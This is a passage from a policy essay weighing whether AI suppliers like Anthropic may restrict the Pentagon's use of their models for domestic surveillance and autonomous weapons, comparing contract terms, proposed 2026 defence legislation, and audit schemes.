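It is also debatable whether the Pentagon's demand was the democratic choice. Congress has not forbidden agencies to use AI to analyse purchased data about millions of Americans, but it never voted to allow it either. The "any lawful use" requirement came from Hegseth, an appointed official. Gantt replies that if an administration fails to regulate itself, voters can judge that at the next election. But voters can only judge what they know about, and agencies keep most surveillance secret.

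The government's best argument against private terms is operational, but it supports less than the government wants. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* separates who controls a deployed system from what the system may lawfully do. On control, Trump's memorandum orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or secretly alter an AI system that their staff depend on. An agency could insist on this and still accept a contractual ban on domestic surveillance, because the ban would not give the supplier a way to switch the system off.

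### Regulation by contract

Tillipman criticizes mostly the government. She argues that the United States is drifting into "regulation by contract", in which the rules for military AI come from agreements with individual suppliers. Those agreements bind only the parties that sign them, and they aren't designed to provide public debate or lasting rules. After the backlash against OpenAI's deal, for example, Altman announced new surveillance terms by posting an internal memo on X, where officials and researchers argued about the wording.

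She adds that the administration is removing many purchasing rules that no statute requires. With fewer default rules, more depends on what each company can negotiate.

This criticism applies to the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause as much as to Anthropic's restrictions, since officials wrote both into contracts without a vote in Congress. Tillipman concludes that Congress and the courts should answer these questions, but someone could accept her argument and still want a company to keep its restrictions until they do.

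Gantt also considers private limits fragile because a new chief executive or board could quietly revise them. He notes that Anthropic has already weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when its models are too dangerous to release. He expected a stock market listing to make costly restrictions even harder to keep. Anthropic listed in November 2026, but Fortune reported that its share structure gives public shareholders almost no control, so the greater risk is probably that the founders change their minds. Government policy can be fragile too, as when Trump's memorandum revoked its 2024 predecessor, signed by President Joe Biden, in a single sentence.

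### What a supplier answers for

The case for private limits starts from the idea that companies are responsible for what they knowingly supply. Suppose a foreign government asks a company for software to find peaceful dissidents, which is legal in that country. Most people would think the company could refuse, and many would think it should. So the legality of a use does not settle whether a supplier should agree to it. A democratic government can reply that it deserves more deference because it has elections and independent courts, but that argument depends on how well those institutions work, not only on whether the use is legal.

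Dunstan Allison-Hope and Iain Levine, who both advise on business and human rights, argue in *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of ‘All Lawful Use’* (2026) that American law falls short as well. They mention the lack of a federal privacy law and Section 702 of FISA, under which agencies collect many Americans' communications without a warrant while targeting foreigners abroad. They also worry that a company that accepts "all lawful use" from Washington will find it harder to refuse the same words from a more repressive government.

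Allison-Hope and Levine want companies to follow international human rights standards, as the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights recommend. But in a contract negotiation, the company's unelected lawyers would interpret those standards. The standards would also require much more than Anthropic asked for. Its surveillance restriction protected Americans, but human rights apply to everyone, so the argument supports a broader restriction that the Pentagon would have found even less acceptable.

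Jovana Davidovic, who studies military ethics at the University of Iowa, told Small Wars Journal (2026) that as weapons systems become more autonomous, their developers' decisions increasingly determine what happens. A developer can reasonably say that an officer was responsible if she chose every target, but less so if the model chose, because the developer's training and testing then replaced much of her judgement.

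### Companies as a check on surveillance

The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein showed in *Surveillance Intermediaries* (2018) that technology companies were already limiting government surveillance. The government needs the cooperation of firms such as Apple, Google and Facebook because they hold so much of people's data. These firms can insist on strict legal procedure, fight orders in court, design products that make surveillance harder, or campaign for new laws. In 2016, for example, Apple contested an order to help the FBI unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone.

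An AI supplier is in a weaker position than Apple was. Apple's customers wanted it to protect their phones, so resisting the FBI was also good business. Most of the people an agency might track with Claude are not the customers paying for that deployment. The agency also has the data already and can analyse it with another company's model.

Rozenshtein thought that resistance by companies can strengthen self-government when it brings Congress, the courts and the public into a decision, but can undermine self-government when a company's technical changes prevent surveillance that the law authorises. By this standard, Anthropic's public refusal is easier to defend than a hidden safeguard would have been, because the refusal started a national argument and left the Pentagon free to buy another model.

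### Whether private limits displace legislation

Gantt's most worrying claim is that private limits reduce pressure for better limits. If a contract quietly prevents an abuse, nobody protests and no committee holds a hearing. He contrasts this with FISA, which Congress passed in 1978 after a Senate inquiry exposed domestic spying by the CIA and FBI, and amended in 2008 after further revelations about the NSA.

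The 2008 amendment is an awkward example for him because it created Section 702, the provision that Allison-Hope and Levine criticise. It also gave legal immunity to telephone companies that had helped with the earlier surveillance. Exposure does lead to legislation, but the legislation may authorise much of what angered the public.

Congress's record on AI partly supports Gantt. Congress mostly asked for information while Anthropic's restrictions applied without controversy. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, trace requirements in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. The fiscal 2024 act required a briefing whenever the Pentagon changed Directive 3000.09, and the fiscal 2025 act required annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons. The fiscal 2026 act required notice within 30 days when officials waived the directive's reviews. None of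 these provisions banned a use. But Congress might have done no more even without Anthropic's limits.

After the dispute became public, senators proposed statutory prohibitions. In the first eight days of June 2026, Kirsten Gillibrand introduced *S. 4656*, on the Pentagon's use of AI; Mark Kelly introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act*; and Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act* (HALO Act). Chris Coons and Jack Reed, two senior Democrats on defence, introduced a fourth bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee accepted language based largely on the Coons-Reed bill into the committee's draft defence bill, which the committee finished on 10 June.

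Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) links these provisions to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The war in Iran probably contributed too, and the bills all appeared in June partly because the committee wrote its draft then. But Anthropic's limits seem to have helped prompt legislation once the Pentagon publicly rejected them. If the Pentagon had quietly accepted them, Gantt's prediction might have been right.

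### What the defence bill would change

The Coons-Reed bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, would bar the Pentagon from using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. It would also ban using AI to monitor, track or profile people in the United States without a warrant, "regardless of the origin of the data used". That ban seems to cover an analyst using purchased location records to trace several thousand Americans.

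However, the same sentence ends with an exception for activities "in accordance with applicable provisions of law". If her agency's lawyers are right that the tracing is legal, they will say the exception applies. A privacy lawyer could answer that the exception applies only if some law authorises the tracing, because a ban that allowed everything not already prohibited would forbid almost nothing new. Lawyers have nearly the same argument about the words "Consistent with applicable laws" in OpenAI's contract. The Arms Control Association notes that the committee's text protects people from domestic surveillance less specifically than other Democratic proposals.

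On weapons, the Coons-Reed bill bans lethal force by autonomous systems without "appropriate levels of human judgment", the standard in Directive 3000.09. It sorts weapons into two levels by how dangerous a failure would be, not by how much a person has to do. The committee's draft is more concrete, requiring a way for operators to intervene and records of the data and logic behind target selection. The officer who approved 40 targets in ten minutes could still do so, but investigators could later see what the model had shown her. Schiff's bill, whose text appears in the *HALO Act*, explicitly covers systems that only recommend targets and requires accountable individuals for each one.

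The Coons-Reed bill would also let a weapon that nobody continuously monitors skip the usual review if the Secretary finds it safer than supervised alternatives and no congressional defence committee objects within 30 days. The weapon would still need appropriate human judgement before it used lethal force. The Pentagon could challenge the committees' power to object, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot overrule the executive without passing a law.

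The House bill is less detailed. According to Basumallik and colleagues, it gives the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, including procedures for identifying the commanders responsible for each use of force. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, asked for more. Its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) asked both armed services committees to guarantee that service members have the final decision, citing Vice President JD Vance's calls for humans to keep making such decisions.

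Neither chamber's version seems to settle whether a supplier may restrict the Pentagon's use of its models. The table of contents of the Senate's draft, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), lists sections on competition in AI purchasing and on adding alternative models to the Pentagon's platform, but none on suppliers' usage terms.

The bill has moved slowly. Senate Democrats blocked it in July over the Iran war (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*). The House passed its own version that month by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). By mid-October the Senate's version had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). On 12 November Democrats were trying to remove a measure on technology cooperation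 with Israel (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*). Congress usually finishes the bill in December, so at the start of that month the AI provisions could still change or disappear.

### Contract and statute compared

| | Contract | Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A company and an agency | Congress and the president |
| Who is bound | The parties, for that company's models | Every agency the statute names, for any model |
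| Publicity | Often secret | Public, though agencies may interpret it in secret |
| Enforcement | The supplier, if it learns of a breach | Congress, courts and inspectors, depending on the statute |
| Ease of repeal | The parties can agree to amend it in days | Congress must pass another law |

A statute's greatest advantage is that an agency cannot escape it by changing suppliers. If Congress banned the analyst's project, she could not move it from Claude to Grok or to a model with downloadable weights. But the Coons-Reed bill would bind only the Pentagon, so the FBI could continue such work unless its contracts or other laws prevented it.

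Statutes don't solve the problem of secrecy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the lawyers and journalists who sued couldn't show that the government was likely to intercept their communications. A person whom the analyst tracked would face the same difficulty, even under a clear statute. A supplier at least knows that it has a contract, although it may not know how the government uses its model on a classified network.

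The procedures that make statutes hard to repeal also make them hard to pass. A president who wanted unrestricted use of AI could veto a ban, and Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override the veto. A company can insist on a restriction without anyone's permission, as long as it is willing to lose the sale.

### Proposals between contract and statute

Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress could put all or part of Directive 3000.09 into law but let the Pentagon waive some requirements. They also suggest that a detailed law could expire after one or two years, which would force Congress to update it. An expiry date would help the law keep up with a fast-moving technology, but it would sacrifice some of the durability that makes a statute attractive. If Congress failed to agree on a replacement, the limits would lapse without a vote to remove them.

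Congress could instead write terms for the contracts. The defence act for fiscal 2026 already directs the intelligence agencies' chief information officer to develop model terms for buying AI, on matters such as data rights and competition, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). Congress could write a similar clause banning the analysis of purchased data about Americans without a warrant, and require the Pentagon to include it in every AI agreement unless it explained an exception to Congress. Elected representatives would then have set the limit, which should satisfy Gantt. Competition would no longer push suppliers to drop the limit, because none could win business by offering to do so. The clause would also give each supplier a claim for breach of contract if the Pentagon violated it, which a statute alone would not normally do.

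The Pentagon could publish the usage terms of its agreements and keep operational details in a classified annex. Congress has required a similar format for waivers of Directive 3000.09: the notice to its committees must be unclassified but can have a classified annex. Officials might object that publishing limits on weapons would help enemies plan. That objection is much weaker for limits on surveillance of Americans, and OpenAI has already published parts of its contract.

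Independent audits would check whether anyone follows the terms, which publishing them does not do. In the abstract of *What Rights Do AI Companies Have in Government Contracts?*, Tillipman argues that the public debate has focused on the wrong question, and that the government's failure to secure transparency, audit rights and safeguards matters more. She is concerned with what the government can learn about the product it buys, but enforcing a usage limit also requires auditing the government. Inspectors with security clearances could audit both the product and the government's use of it, and report to Congress without showing classified prompts to the supplier.

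Such an audit might take less work than it sounds. In the earlier example, military users sent 10 million prompts a week, of which 100 were forbidden. Inspectors who read prompts at random would need to check about 300,000 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one violation. But the classifier flagged about 10,100 prompts, including 95 of the forbidden ones, so a random sample of about 320 flagged prompts would give the same chance. At five minutes per prompt, one inspector could finish the 27 hours of work in a week.
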